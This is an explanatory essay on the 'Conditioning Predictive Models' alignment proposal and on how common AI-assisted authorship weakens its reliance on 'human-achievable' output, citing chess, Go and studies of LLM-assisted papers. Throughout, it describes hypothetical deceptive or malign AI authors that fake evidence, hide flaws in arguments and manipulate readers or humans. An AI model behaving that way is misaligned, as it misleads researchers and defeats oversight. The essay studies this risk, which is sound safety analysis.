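# AI-assisted human work and the limits of "human-achievable" output from predictive models

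## Asking a predictive model for human work

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. In pre-training, developers run an enormous quantity of writing through it, most of it from the internet, and adjust it to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) as accurately as they can. One proposal in AI safety assumes that the resulting model only predicts text. If so, people can get useful work out of it by having it predict the work of a capable human, and they can avoid danger by never requesting work that no human could have done. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes the proposal in detail, along with most of the reasons it might fail.

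A predictive model, in their sense, outputs what it expects to observe next, given its input so far, and pursues no other goal. It isn't obvious that a trained language model fits this description. They list alternatives, including a loose bundle of heuristics and an agent that poses as a predictor while working towards its own aim. For most of the argument, they assume the predictive description is right and ask what would follow. They also assume that each output is the model's best guess at that point, and that the model never gives a worse answer now to make later text easier to predict.

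The camera comparison comes from "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and others, in which a model predicts what a camera in a vault will show. The vault holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the footage can look the same as if the diamond were still there, and a perfect predictor of footage gives the same prediction in both cases. For a language model, the data-collection process takes the place of the camera. It is the route by which events become training text. Somebody does something, somebody writes about it, the writing goes online, a company scrapes and filters the page, and software cuts it into tokens. A prompt cannot get at anything that leaves no trace along this route.

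### Conditioning on observations

Conditioning means giving the model observations, by prompt or by further training (fine-tuning), so that it predicts what would follow if they were real. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), a forerunner of the 2023 paper, gives the example of a prompt that introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes the Earth. To continue it well, a model has to work out, at least implicitly, what sort of world would contain such a broadcast, including how society had changed by then and how long before the impact communications went down. The model draws on likely worlds, so a request for a lot of paperclips yields a person buying them at a shop rather than a machine turning the planet into paperclips.

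The model therefore infers the probable causes of its observations, then predicts what else those causes would produce. For example, if someone finds treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday. How well the model infers causes depends on what it learned in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a text reporting that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he moved to be near his family. A model whose training data revealed that he grew up in the Bay Area would need another explanation, perhaps an earthquake. The two models would then be predicting text from quite different worlds, and the person who wrote the prompt may not know which world the output comes from.

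The argument requires only that a model's output shift roughly as it would if something inside the model had worked out what probably caused the prompt. When a reader of the forum version of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues objected that the framing seemed extremely strong, a co-author replied that they did not expect a real model to do anything like literal backward inference, and that the phrase was meant as a conceptual aid.

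Authorship raises the same problem as the vault. A user may want to condition the model on the fact that a human wrote a certain text, but can only condition it on observations, such as a human's name at the top of the page, a note that no AI took part, or a web address where humans usually post. The model's output then reflects all the ways such a page might have come about, some of which involve no human author. More observations help. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on text that carries genuine dates and addresses, and adding news coverage or cryptographically signed endorsements to the prompt. But these are still observations, and somebody could have faked any of them.

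Extra evidence in a prompt excludes some alternatives better than others. Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) describes a prompt in which Alice calls herself the world's best alignment researcher and does well on a set of research tasks. She may be what she claims to be, a confused human who is overconfident and got lucky, or an AI with hostile aims that is playing along until it can act on them. Jermyn then adds 132 theorems that Alice has proved. This makes the confused human much less likely but not the hostile AI, which can also prove theorems. If anything, the hostile AI's share of the remaining probability goes up.

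### Predicting human researchers

The 2023 paper uses alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, as its running example because it seems to contain all the hard parts. The same methods should carry over to other tasks of similar difficulty, according to the paper. Its trials used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now outdated, but they still illustrate the idea. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model produced a bland article that began by regretting that no single solution exists. This was a reasonable prediction, since a paper with that title at the time would probably not have contained a solution. When the words "ARC Technical Report" were added in front (ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a research organisation), the continuation at least claimed to present a full solution. The model was equally capable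 in both runs, but the second prompt pointed to a different kind of document by a different kind of author. The trials did not show whether the result was the model's best attempt at a solution or only a likely-looking imitation of one.

A more modest scheme would train a model to imitate existing researchers. Hubinger and colleagues expect imitation to reach only about the level of the people imitated, whereas a predictor can in principle produce what a human who has never existed would write, in circumstances that have never arisen. A prompt might show a researcher starting a project and then ask for the state of it a year later, or it might ask repeatedly for one researcher's best working day. The predicted humans have an easier job than real ones in one respect, because they only have to find the answer, and the people who read the output put it into practice.

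### When the likeliest author is an AI

All of this assumes that a good human is the best explanation of good work. Hubinger and colleagues treat the failure of that assumption as a major challenge. They saw a small sign of it when another GPT-3.5 model wrote an essay on the future of AI and, in the last line, credited it to "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had fine-tuned the model, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI, and because the model named the author as Sophia when the researchers moved the question of authorship to the top of the article.

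As AI systems write more of the internet, they also write more of the training text, which raises the prior probability that any given page has an AI author. Asking for higher-quality work can raise the probability further, as the paper illustrates with chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation for an exceptionally strong game was that exceptional human players had played it. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a machine. The same request would therefore point to different players in each year, because the population able to meet it had changed. Something similar should happen in any field where AI systems overtake people, with the size of the effect depending on how common AI authors are and how often each kind of author produces work of the requested quality.

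The danger in predicting an AI's writing comes from misaligned authors, systems whose aims conflict with those of the people they are supposed to serve. Hubinger and colleagues grant that the prediction would be fine if all the AI systems that might have written the text were trustworthy. If a prompt shows a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated one year from now, humans may have found it, or a deceptive AI may have published it in wording meant to manipulate its readers, including those who read it early through a predictive model. The second explanation sounds far-fetched, but when Hubinger and colleagues wrote, humans were also very unlikely to find a full solution within a year, so the model has to choose among improbable explanations.

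A predictive model can imitate such an AI without being superintelligent itself and without any real example in its training data. It only needs to represent the possibility of such a system and guess what it would write. The paper compares this to a human researcher who does his best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would, and whose advice nobody should take even though he is only human.

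Better prompts help only up to a point. An AI that could fake any evidence, including signed endorsements, would explain every observation about equally well. If a user conditions on something to which the model assigns a lower probability than it does to such an AI already existing, the faking AI becomes the leading explanation. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predicting the future this way is safe if misaligned AI was unlikely to arise anyway and unsafe if it was likely, so without some additional technique, the method does not reduce the overall risk.

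They mostly proceed as if looking at a text that the model attributes to a malign superintelligence were always fatal. This working rule is deliberately severe, and it is hard to defend as a description, since a weak model's guess at superintelligent persuasion may be only weakly persuasive. They concede that the guess would be inexact but maintain that it could still be quite dangerous. Even if reading it harms nobody, text written to mislead is a bad foundation for alignment research.

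### Asking for less

The paper's simplest remedy is to ask for less. If every request stays within what a human would be likely to produce, a human remains the most likely author of the answer. Even users who want better work have reason not to ask for more than the model can do, because such a request makes an AI author more probable without improving the output. Hubinger and colleagues propose listing conditionals, each less likely than the one before, measuring how output quality changes down the list, and stopping where it no longer improves. They call the point where the request just matches the model's ability the "capability elicitation frontier".

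If "human-achievable" is read most strictly, a user could ask only for work that a median human could do, which would not help much with unsolved research problems. The authors hope that careful conditioning can raise the limit to the best that any conceivable human or group of humans could do, a level they call "max human." They later define it more concretely as any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, and they suggest five years. If a user asks for something above this level, the model will almost certainly predict the work of an AI, and the authors don't claim that their method works there. They hope that the first models powerful enough to transform the world will have abilities below the max human level, and that people can use those abilities to align the more powerful models that follow.

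On this argument, a request for work above the ceiling of what people could possibly do is unsafe, but a request below it is not necessarily safe. This is because the model infers who probably did the work, rather than whether people could have done it. For example, a proof that an excellent team could find in five years is below the ceiling, but if AI systems produce such proofs every week, the author is still more likely to be an AI.

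### Which models the argument fits

The argument applies best to models that have only been pre-trained. Developers usually train models further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want. In the variant called RLHF, the rewards are based on human judgements. The "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" of Hubinger and colleagues is that RLHF merely conditions the pre-trained model, much as a very long prompt might. They considered this plausible but uncertain. If it is false, RLHF may produce an agent that seeks reward, and no prompt will turn such an agent into a prediction of a human.

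Whether a model is still predictive after later training remains in dispute. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues for continuity. In its account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real humans and both real and fictional AI systems, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's own account of the theory, *Persona selection model*, says this basic picture remains true after the later training. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, which adopts the framework, notes that the theory leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger finds misalignment from pre-training increasingly unlikely and worries more about reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes on long tasks in the world. The word "predictive" is also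 most doubtful for models trained in this way.

### Humans who use AI

Even for a purely predictive model, the proposal depends on a clear division between human authors and AI authors. Neither of the two kinds of player in the chess example is a person getting help from a chess program. Hubinger and colleagues mostly mean people who work without AI assistance, and they say so more than once, but in one place they refer to predicting "(augmented) humans" without explaining the augmentation. The difference mattered little with the models of early 2023. Since then, many people have begun to write, program and do research with AI systems, and they publish the results under their own names. A model that predicts one of these people has predicted a human, as the proposal requires, which raises the question of what happens to the proposal when the humans it relies on use AI.

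## What "human-achievable" means when people work with AI

The phrase "human-achievable" can describe a piece of work or the way somebody made it. In the first sense, a proof is human-achievable if a person could have found it, regardless of who or what did. The second sense requires that a person actually found it, and it also matters what help they had. Until recently there was little reason to separate these senses, because people produced nearly all written work. But when a researcher publishes a proof that a language model drafted, the proof may be human-achievable only in the first sense, since it may be well within human ability even though no human found it.

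### Why the history matters

A text has the same effect on its reader no matter who wrote it. If a careful mathematician and a misaligned AI would produce the same proof word for word, the AI's copy is as safe as the mathematician's. This seems to be a reason not to care at all about how a text was produced.

Users can't specify an output word for word; if they could, they wouldn't need the model. They instead describe a type of text, such as a solution to a research problem, and a huge number of texts fit the description. Some are right, some contain honest mistakes, and some contain a flaw the author included to mislead. Users can't reliably tell these apart by reading them. If they could, they could have the model write a thousand candidates and keep the good ones, no matter whose work it was predicting. Since they can't, the text they get depends on whose work the model predicts. A human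 researcher writes mostly to solve the problem, and perhaps also to please a referee, but a misaligned AI writes to serve its own aims, and a prediction of its work will reflect those aims.

Requiring that a human could have produced an output limits how skilled its author can be, but doesn't rule out harmful aims. Taken literally, the requirement excludes almost nothing, because a person could type any page that a person can read, including one that a superintelligence composed to manipulate its readers. A more sensible reading excludes work that is too difficult for humans. But misleading people often doesn't take superhuman ability, and an AI could hide a bad argument in a paper no better than a competent graduate student's.

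Hubinger and colleagues judge whether a prediction is safe by how the predicted text was produced rather than by its quality. They think articles written exclusively by humans, even rare and unlikely ones, are probably fairly safe to predict, but they say this is not true of articles written by AI systems. They also argue that anyone who trusts a model's step-by-step reasoning has to believe that the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner at each step.

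They consider one way to rely on the output alone, by accepting only proofs that a machine can check. Then it might not matter if the model was predicting a malign superintelligence, because no valid output could do harm. They doubt that this would work. People know how to formally verify almost nothing they want from a powerful AI, and the checking software would probably have weaknesses, especially if a human ever looked at the output. Even a perfect checker can confirm only that a theorem follows from its premises, not that it means what the surrounding text claims.

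For most work, then, the output is useful only as evidence of how it was produced. It used to be good evidence because AI help was rare, and a limit on difficulty works as a limit on authorship only while that remains true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field produces 1,000 proofs of a certain difficulty each year and AI contributes to 10 of them. A proof picked at random then has a 99 per cent chance of being unaided work. If AI contributes to 600 of them, the chance falls to 40 per cent, even though the proofs are no harder and people could still have found every one.

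### Five readings

Once AI help is common, a person who asks for human-achievable work could mean at least five things. Each would give a different human baseline, which is the distribution of human work that the request is meant to stay within.

- The strict reading covers work that people do now with no AI system taking part, using skills that no AI system taught them.
- The ceiling reading covers everything that some conceivable person or group could do without AI, whether or not anyone ever does it.
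- The taught reading covers all work in which no AI system takes part at the time, including work by people who learned from AI beforehand.
- The assisted reading also admits work for which a person is responsible but to which an AI system contributed content, wording or decisions.
- The signed reading covers whatever a person puts their name to, including work that an AI system produced with no person shaping its content.

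The strict, taught, assisted and signed readings all concern a work's history, and each is wider than the one before it, except that the signed reading leaves out anonymous work. The ceiling reading concerns output. It is a set of possible works and contains no information about how often anyone produces them, so it doesn't supply the distribution a predictive model needs.

The wider readings correspond to things people already do. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) expect people to respond to better AI by delegating to it, receiving aid from it or learning from it. Delegating a whole task and signing the result produces signed work, and receiving aid produces assisted work. Learning is easy to overlook because it leaves no identifiable AI contribution in the finished text.

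It also makes the strict reading hard to keep. People who use AI systems every day pick up habits from them, and a programmer who has done so for two years can hardly say which of her habits came from a machine. The strict reading will describe the present work of fewer people each year. Anyone who wants to preserve it will have to take the baseline from the past or from an imagined world.

### Which reading the 2023 proposal needs

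Hubinger and colleagues don't explicitly choose between these readings, but their wording narrows the options. Their basic proposal is to predict humans doing complex tasks "in the absence of AIs", either now or in the future. In section 6.2, on possible uses of a powerful predictive model, they claim to know how to align models only up to the level people could ever reach "without AI assistance". In section 6.4, they describe their strategy as predicting humans who solve the problem themselves, also without AI assistance.

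The statements in sections 6.2 and 6.4 are similar but restrict different things, and the proposal needs both. Section 6.2 sets an upper limit on capability, which is the ceiling reading. Section 6.4 describes how the predicted people work, which is a matter of history. The predicted work can be as good as the best that people could ever do, provided that the people doing it are unaided.

The unexplained phrase "(augmented) humans" in section 3.2.1 is harder to reconcile with section 6.4. Elsewhere in the paper, "augment" refers to help from AI, as in the suggestion to use a predictive model early on to augment existing alignment researchers. If it has the same meaning in section 3.2.1, the predicted people may use AI, and the passage contradicts section 6.4.

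The context makes this unlikely. The model would augment the real researchers who read its output, whereas section 3.2.1 is about the people the model predicts. The same passage sets the human ceiling, and the stated reason is that the method avoids simulating AIs. Since that ceiling already assumes capable colleagues, perfect conditions and plenty of time, "augmented" most naturally refers to these advantages. That is still a guess about one unexplained word, and the authors may not have considered ordinary researchers with AI assistants.

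Whether they could accept a reading that allows earlier learning from an AI depends on which danger they have in mind. A person who learned from an AI system last year and works alone today fits the words "without AI assistance". But in section 2.4.1 they discuss predictions that influence their own outcomes, and conclude that the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AI systems, so nobody in it could have learned from one. They are less strict in section 3.2.4, where they consider a predicted human who knows about an AI system and plans around its strengths. This makes the model more confident that the human's world contains AIs, which they regard as a problem, though possibly a smaller one than predicting an AI.

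### What each choice costs

Requiring unaided work makes the method less useful, and Hubinger and colleagues call the restriction to humans the main way their argument that the method is competitive could fail. Some of the loss comes from limiting output to what an unaided person could produce. Some also occurs well below that limit, when a model works through a long problem in steps. People divide problems into pieces that suit people, but the model may be good at different pieces. If it predicts how an unaided person would divide the work, it may do substantially worse than it could.

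An analysis by Lucassen and others separates the risk of doing too little from the risk of asking for too much. "Timeout risk" is the chance that another developer causes a catastrophe while a careful developer makes slow progress. "Simulation risk" is the chance that an ambitious request leads the model to predict a manipulative superintelligence. Choosing a reading of "human-achievable" trades one risk against the other. The strict reading gives the most protection from AI influence and the least useful work. The taught reading also allows what people have learned from AI. The assisted reading allows the best work people now produce, but also contributions that an AI system chose. The signed reading sacrifices no usefulness but gives almost no protection, since an AI system could have done all the work before a person signed it.

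Requiring unaided work has become a bigger disadvantage since 2023 because real researchers now have AI assistants. Section 6.4 addresses why anyone would predict unaided researchers when real ones could just do the work. Its answer is that asking the model to suppose that things go well may be less risky than waiting for them to go well in reality, so long as the model assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. That answer compared predicted researchers with real ones when neither group used AI. Now there is little point in predicting a team that works without AI unless it would outperform real researchers who use it.

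### Tools that choose

The readings differ most clearly in borderline cases. The table shows whether the work in five such cases counts as human-achievable under each reading.

| Case | Strict | Ceiling | Taught | Assisted | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay corrected with a dictionary spell-checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem | Yes | Yes, if ordinary computers are allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
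| Correspondence chess game played with an engine | No | Yes, unless the play is too strong | No | Yes, if the player makes the decisions | Yes |
| Professional Go game by a player who studied with AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof that a model drafted and a researcher signed | No | Yes, if people could have found it | No | Yes, if the researcher shaped it | Yes |

A dictionary spell-checker compares each typed word with a list and suggests similar ones. It changes the text, but its suggestions depend on what the writer typed, and it doesn't influence the argument. A definition of unassisted writing that excluded spell-checked text would exclude a large share of what people have written on computers. Newer software sold for the same purpose may use a language model to rewrite whole paragraphs. That rewriting belongs under the assisted reading, so a product's name isn't enough to tell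 which kind of help the writer had.

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, and they used a computer to check that none of these could occur in one. If "human-achievable" means achievable by people working with pencil and paper, the proof may not qualify. Under the five-year limit that Hubinger and colleagues suggest, whether it qualifies depends on how many people are assumed to do the checking.

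Yet the proof is harmless in the relevant sense. Appel and Haken decided what the program should test and what would count as success. A bug could have made the answer wrong, but what readers would do with the answer could not have influenced it. A strict limit on output might therefore reject this proof while accepting a manipulative essay that any good writer could have written.

It matters whether a tool can select content in pursuit of an aim. To do this, it needs real choices that the person hasn't already made, and something has to guide those choices towards a result. The spell-checker has very few choices, and the four-colour program had none that could serve a purpose of its own. A language model that drafts a page of argument has an enormous number. It may have no aim itself, but it may be predicting an author who has one.

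Chess engines clearly meet this condition, since they choose moves in order to win. People don't usually call them generative AI, so a definition of unaided work that mentions only generative AI would still miss many of them. Correspondence chess, in which players may take days over a move, has had to address whether players can use engines. According to the *Rules of play* of the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), players in "Traditional" games may use books and databases of past games, but not software that generates move recommendations. In "Advanced" games, they may consult engines.

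An earlier copy of the CCLA rules also bans table bases, which are stored solutions to endgames with few pieces. A player only has to look up the position, so a table base resembles a book more than an engine, but it still tells the player which move to make. CCLA therefore drew its line according to what a tool does for the player, not how it works. The rules have a different purpose from the safety proposal, however. CCLA wants a contest between individuals, so it also forbids players to consult one another, whereas Hubinger and colleagues are happy to predict a large group of people working together.

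Even this line allows some engine analysis. In *Use of engines in correspondence games*, a forum thread on the chess site Lichess, one player points out that a good correspondence player will have used an engine to analyse openings deeply before the game begins. A game played without help from the first move can therefore still contain moves that an engine found, so it meets the taught reading but fails the strict one. According to the same thread, Lichess bans engines in correspondence games and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them. One poster thinks the federation gave up because it couldn't enforce a ban. A forum post is weak evidence of the federation's motives, but a ban is hard to enforce because a list of moves doesn't show who chose them.

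For some players, engines have weakened the link between a result and the player credited with it. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes a period when players relied mainly on printed sources and the best of them won decisively. Hans Berliner finished three points ahead of the field in the fifth World Championship, and the paper's author, a tournament player, won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. The paper presents correspondence chess as an early warning for accountants, doctors, lawyers and artists, and predicts that their professions will come under stress within a decade. This is one player's forecast, and most professional work is less closed than chess. Still, the comparison is fair in one respect. Once everyone may use an engine, a player's name on a strong game is poor evidence that the player could have found the moves alone.

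A chess engine is a fairly safe collaborator because its aim is fixed and its moves can affect almost nothing beyond the board. A system that contributes a paragraph of research advice can affect far more, and its aims are harder to establish. People should look for danger wherever a system selects content, but the amount of danger also depends on the system's aim and on how much the selected content can do.

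A proof that a model drafted and a researcher signed leaves more room for interpretation than a chess game. Under the ceiling reading, it counts as human-achievable if people could have found it, however little the researcher did. The strict and taught readings exclude it because an AI system selected the steps. Under the assisted reading, the answer depends on the researcher's contribution. The proof could qualify if she set the problem, rejected two drafts and rewrote the central lemma. If she posted the first draft unread, the assisted reading excludes it, though the signed reading still admits it. The published proof could look the same in both cases.

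Her signature has some value because she is answerable for mistakes and so has a reason to check. A formal proof checker could add more by removing most doubt about whether the theorem follows. But readers of a mathematics paper also learn which lemmas seem worth extending and what the result is supposed to mean, and those parts may also have come from the model.

### People who learned from AI

Professional Go provides the best evidence on people who learn from an AI system and then work without it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and by 2017 other superhuman programs had followed. Shin and colleagues looked for a change in human play around that time, using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They considered only the first 60 moves of each game.

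The researchers scored the moves with KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. For each position, KataGo simulated 10,000 patterns of play and chose its own best move. The researchers then compared the chance of winning after that move with the chance after the human's move. A move scores 100 if it is as good as KataGo's choice, and loses a point for every percentage point by which it lowers the chance of winning. Average move quality changed comparatively little over the first 66 years, but rose clearly after 2016 and 2017.

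After superhuman programs arrived, players also began to play novel moves earlier in the game, and those moves got better. The researchers counted a move as novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence absent from every earlier game in the database. Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored about 0.6 points below other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap.

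Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised what the programs did, which would make their moves AI output that a human happened to deliver. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose in later moves, at least up to move 50, even though 99 per cent of opening sequences are new by move 21 and nobody could have memorised the right reply to each. It rose too in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dated just before the programs arrived so that moves copied from such games would no longer count as new.

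None of these tests is conclusive alone. A player who had memorised a different program's move, or KataGo's second choice, would have passed the first test. Together, the tests make it hard to believe that memorisation explains everything. The cause of the improvement is less certain, because there was no comparison group of professionals who had never seen the programs play, and the researchers leave open whether novelty led to better decisions. Using KataGo to judge the moves could also favour players who had picked up its style, since they studied programs of the same general kind. But KataGo is so much stronger than humans that its judgements are probably close to right, and a sudden improvement after 66 years of little change is hard to attribute to chance.

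Go therefore separates the strict reading from the taught one. People chose the moves at the board in both 2015 and 2021, but the distribution of moves changed. The ceiling reading doesn't distinguish the two records, because some conceivable player could have found the new moves at any time. Yet professionals had mostly failed to find them for decades, despite having every incentive to. A predictive model estimates what people would do without AI, which can be far from what they could do without it.

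AI-taught work is safer than assisted work in one important way. The person chooses the content, and the AI system influenced them earlier, usually without knowing what they would later work on, so it can't adjust a particular sentence to mislead a particular reader. But its earlier influence may still affect the work. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a malign superintelligence could manipulate humans into writing text of its choosing, which would get past any filter that removes AI-written text.

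How much this matters depends on whether learners can test what they learn. A Go player who adopts a bad idea loses games and has reason to drop it, but a researcher who learns a mistaken idea about supervising AI systems from an AI system may not find out for years. The Go programs were also built only to win, which was what their human students wanted too. The improvement in professional play is good evidence that people can absorb an AI's ideas and then use their own judgement, but weak evidence about what they would absorb from a deceptive AI.

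## How AI assistance changes the model's guess about who wrote a text

The chess example from Hubinger and colleagues has only two kinds of author, people and machines. If a predictive model treats a researcher who works with AI as either a human or an AI, it ignores the other's contribution to the work. An estimate of which author a request is likely to make the model predict should therefore include her as a separate possibility.

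### Three kinds of author

The author of a text can be unaided, assisted or autonomous. Unaided authors here include people who learned from AI beforehand, and an autonomous author is an AI system whose text nobody shaped. When a user asks for a text of a certain quality, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each:

$$P(a \mid Q) = \frac{P(a)\,P(Q \mid a)}{\sum_b P(b)\,P(Q \mid b)}$$

Here *a* is a kind of author, and *Q* means that the text reaches the requested quality. *P(a)* is the prior, the share of all such texts that this kind of author produces. *P(Q | a)* is the chance that one of those texts reaches the requested quality. The sum covers all three kinds of author, so the probabilities add up to one.

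Suppose, with invented numbers, that the priors are 0.60 for unaided authors, 0.38 for assisted authors and 0.02 for autonomous ones. The quality bar is high, and AI help makes a text ten times as likely to reach it. Out of 10,000 texts, this gives the following results.

| Author | Texts | Chance of reaching the bar | Texts that reach it | Probability | Probability given a human byline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
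| Unaided | 6,000 | 0.001 | 6 | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| Assisted | 3,800 | 0.01 | 38 | 79.2% | 85.6% |
| Autonomous | 200 | 0.02 | 4 | 8.3% | 0.9% |

The last column assumes that human bylines appear on all unaided and assisted texts but on only a tenth of autonomous ones. Adding a byline to the prompt therefore nearly eliminates the autonomous author, but the odds stay at 38 to 6 in favour of assisted over unaided work, because people sign their work whether or not they had help. A user who checks only whether the author is human would see the probability rise from 91.7% to 99.1% and might conclude that the prompt had worked.

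These probabilities apply to each output separately if the model samples a new author every time. Hubinger and colleagues note that if each run has an independent probability *p* of predicting a deceptive AI, a user should expect to encounter one after about 1/*p* runs. By the same arithmetic, someone who requests 12 of these texts without bylines should expect one from an autonomous author and nine or ten from assisted authors. But the runs may not be independent, because if the information available to the model already identifies the kind of author, every run may have the same kind.

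### Why a modest request is no longer enough

The 2023 paper's remedy is to ask for less. A lower bar is easier for authors to reach, so it reduces the advantage of those who are good at difficult work. If the bar is so low that everyone clears it, the advantage disappears and the probabilities equal the priors. In the invented example, a request for ordinary work still has a 40% chance of leading to an author who used AI or was an AI.

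When AI assistance was rare, asking a predictive model for work of modest quality was enough to make it predict text written by an unaided human. AI has since raised the quality of the best work and contributed to a growing share of ordinary work. Asking for lower quality corrects for the first change but not the second, because ordinary work may also be AI-assisted.

Assistance can matter even when it is uncommon. If assisted texts are ten times as likely as unaided ones to have the requested quality, an assisted author becomes the more likely source once assisted authors produce more than one in eleven of the texts that people sign. Whether the actual share exceeds that level depends on the kind of text, and researchers have measured it for several kinds.

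### Scientific papers

Few scientists say when they have used AI, so researchers estimate its use from vocabulary. Language models use certain words unusually often, such as "delve" and "underscore", and these have become much more common in scientific prose since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used 379 such marker words to study about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to estimate how often people would now use the word without language models. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with 33% on the extended line. By that estimate, 67% of abstracts would have lacked the word without AI. Even if AI help always added the word where it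 was missing, a 17-point increase would require AI help in at least 17/67 of abstracts, or about 25%.

The true share is higher, because many assisted abstracts don't contain the word "these". The researchers therefore searched for a large set of words, chosen so that nearly every assisted text should contain at least one. By this measure, AI contributed to 53% of abstracts in 2025, and 68% in December. For full papers, the figures were 77% and 89%.

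The full-paper figures may be too high. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, applied the same estimator to the full text of astronomy papers and got 47% for 2025. They also applied it to neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which language models would not be expected to overuse, and got 51%. This happened because the median paper grew from about 4,500 tokens in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Holzwarth and colleagues' results avoid this problem because they use random 255-word passages. In December 2025, they estimated AI use in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections.

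Saad and Ting's own method measures how often marker words appear relative to a paper's length. They analysed 207,111 papers. They learned how often unaided astronomers use the words from the papers written before 2020, and how often assisted astronomers use them from 392 papers whose authors had disclosed using a language model. They estimate that 20% of papers had AI assistance in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026.

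The 2025 estimate has a statistical range of 46% to 62%, but it also depends on how often astronomers would have used marker words by now without AI, which nobody can observe. Saad and Ting's main estimate assumes that the slow rise from before 2020 continued. If the rise stopped in 2020, the estimate goes up to 80%, and none of the variations they tried brought it below 36%. The 2026 figure relies more on the disclosed papers because marker words have become a weaker sign of AI use. Assisted papers used them at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026, as authors learned to avoid them. A method that ignored this decline would underestimate recent AI use.

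Both studies define assistance broadly. In the astronomy study, a paper counts even if its author only used a language model to check the grammar of one section. Help with ideas or code doesn't count unless it affected the wording. Marker words can't distinguish an assisted paper from an autonomous one, so the estimates combine the two. The estimates might also include some papers by unaided authors who picked up these words from reading AI text, though Holzwarth and colleagues expect this effect to be smaller and slower than that of direct editing.

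*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) classified 18.8% of 2025 abstracts in civil and environmental engineering as influenced by language models, compared with 53% in biomedicine. Engineers may use AI less, but the methods also differ. The engineering study picks out the individual abstracts most likely to be assisted, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues estimate the share of assisted abstracts in the whole collection without identifying which ones they are.

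### What a prompt can tell the model

The relevant prior is the one for the kind of text in the prompt. The date matters a great deal, since the estimated share in astronomy more than quadrupled between 2024 and early 2026. If the prompt has no date, the model has to infer one, and its training text includes decades of papers written before language models were available.

An author's affiliation is also evidence of whether they used AI. For papers from 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate AI use at 28% when the first author worked in the United Kingdom and 85% when the first author worked in South Korea. The figure was 37% across countries where most people speak English natively and 72% elsewhere. A user who adds an affiliation to make a prompt more realistic may therefore unintentionally change the probability the model assigns to AI assistance.

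By contrast, the lack of a disclosure is very weak evidence about whether a paper had AI assistance. Only 0.81% of the 2025 astronomy papers disclosed any AI use, about one for every 66 with a trace of it. If 54% of all the papers had assistance, then so did 53.6% of those that didn't disclose it. A prompt in the form of a normal paper with no disclosure therefore barely changes the model's prior that AI helped write the text.

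### Peer reviews and newspapers

Studies of reviews and news mostly use detectors, which are programs trained to recognise AI text. Detectors generally pick up heavier AI use than counts of marker words do, and they are less reliable on text that mixes human and AI writing.

NeurIPS, a large AI conference, required authors in its position paper track to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes how the organisers tested a detector made by Pangram before using it to enforce this rule. They had GPT-5.5 alter passages from ten papers published before ChatGPT. The detector flagged passages that GPT-5.5 had written from a one-sentence plan. It didn't flag passages that GPT-5.5 had only proofread or copy-edited, and it never flagged one in which GPT-5.5 had supplied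 20% of the text or less.

The detector divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and classifies each one. It flagged at least half the windows in 28.5% of position papers in 2025 and, despite the new rule, in 70.5% in 2026. The share in the datasets and evaluations track rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. It was 1% among papers accepted in 2025 by FAccT, a conference that publishes work similar to the position track's. These shares differ so much that a single prior for "AI research papers" is rather meaningless. The position-paper submissions were confidential, so the rejected ones may never reach a model's training text.

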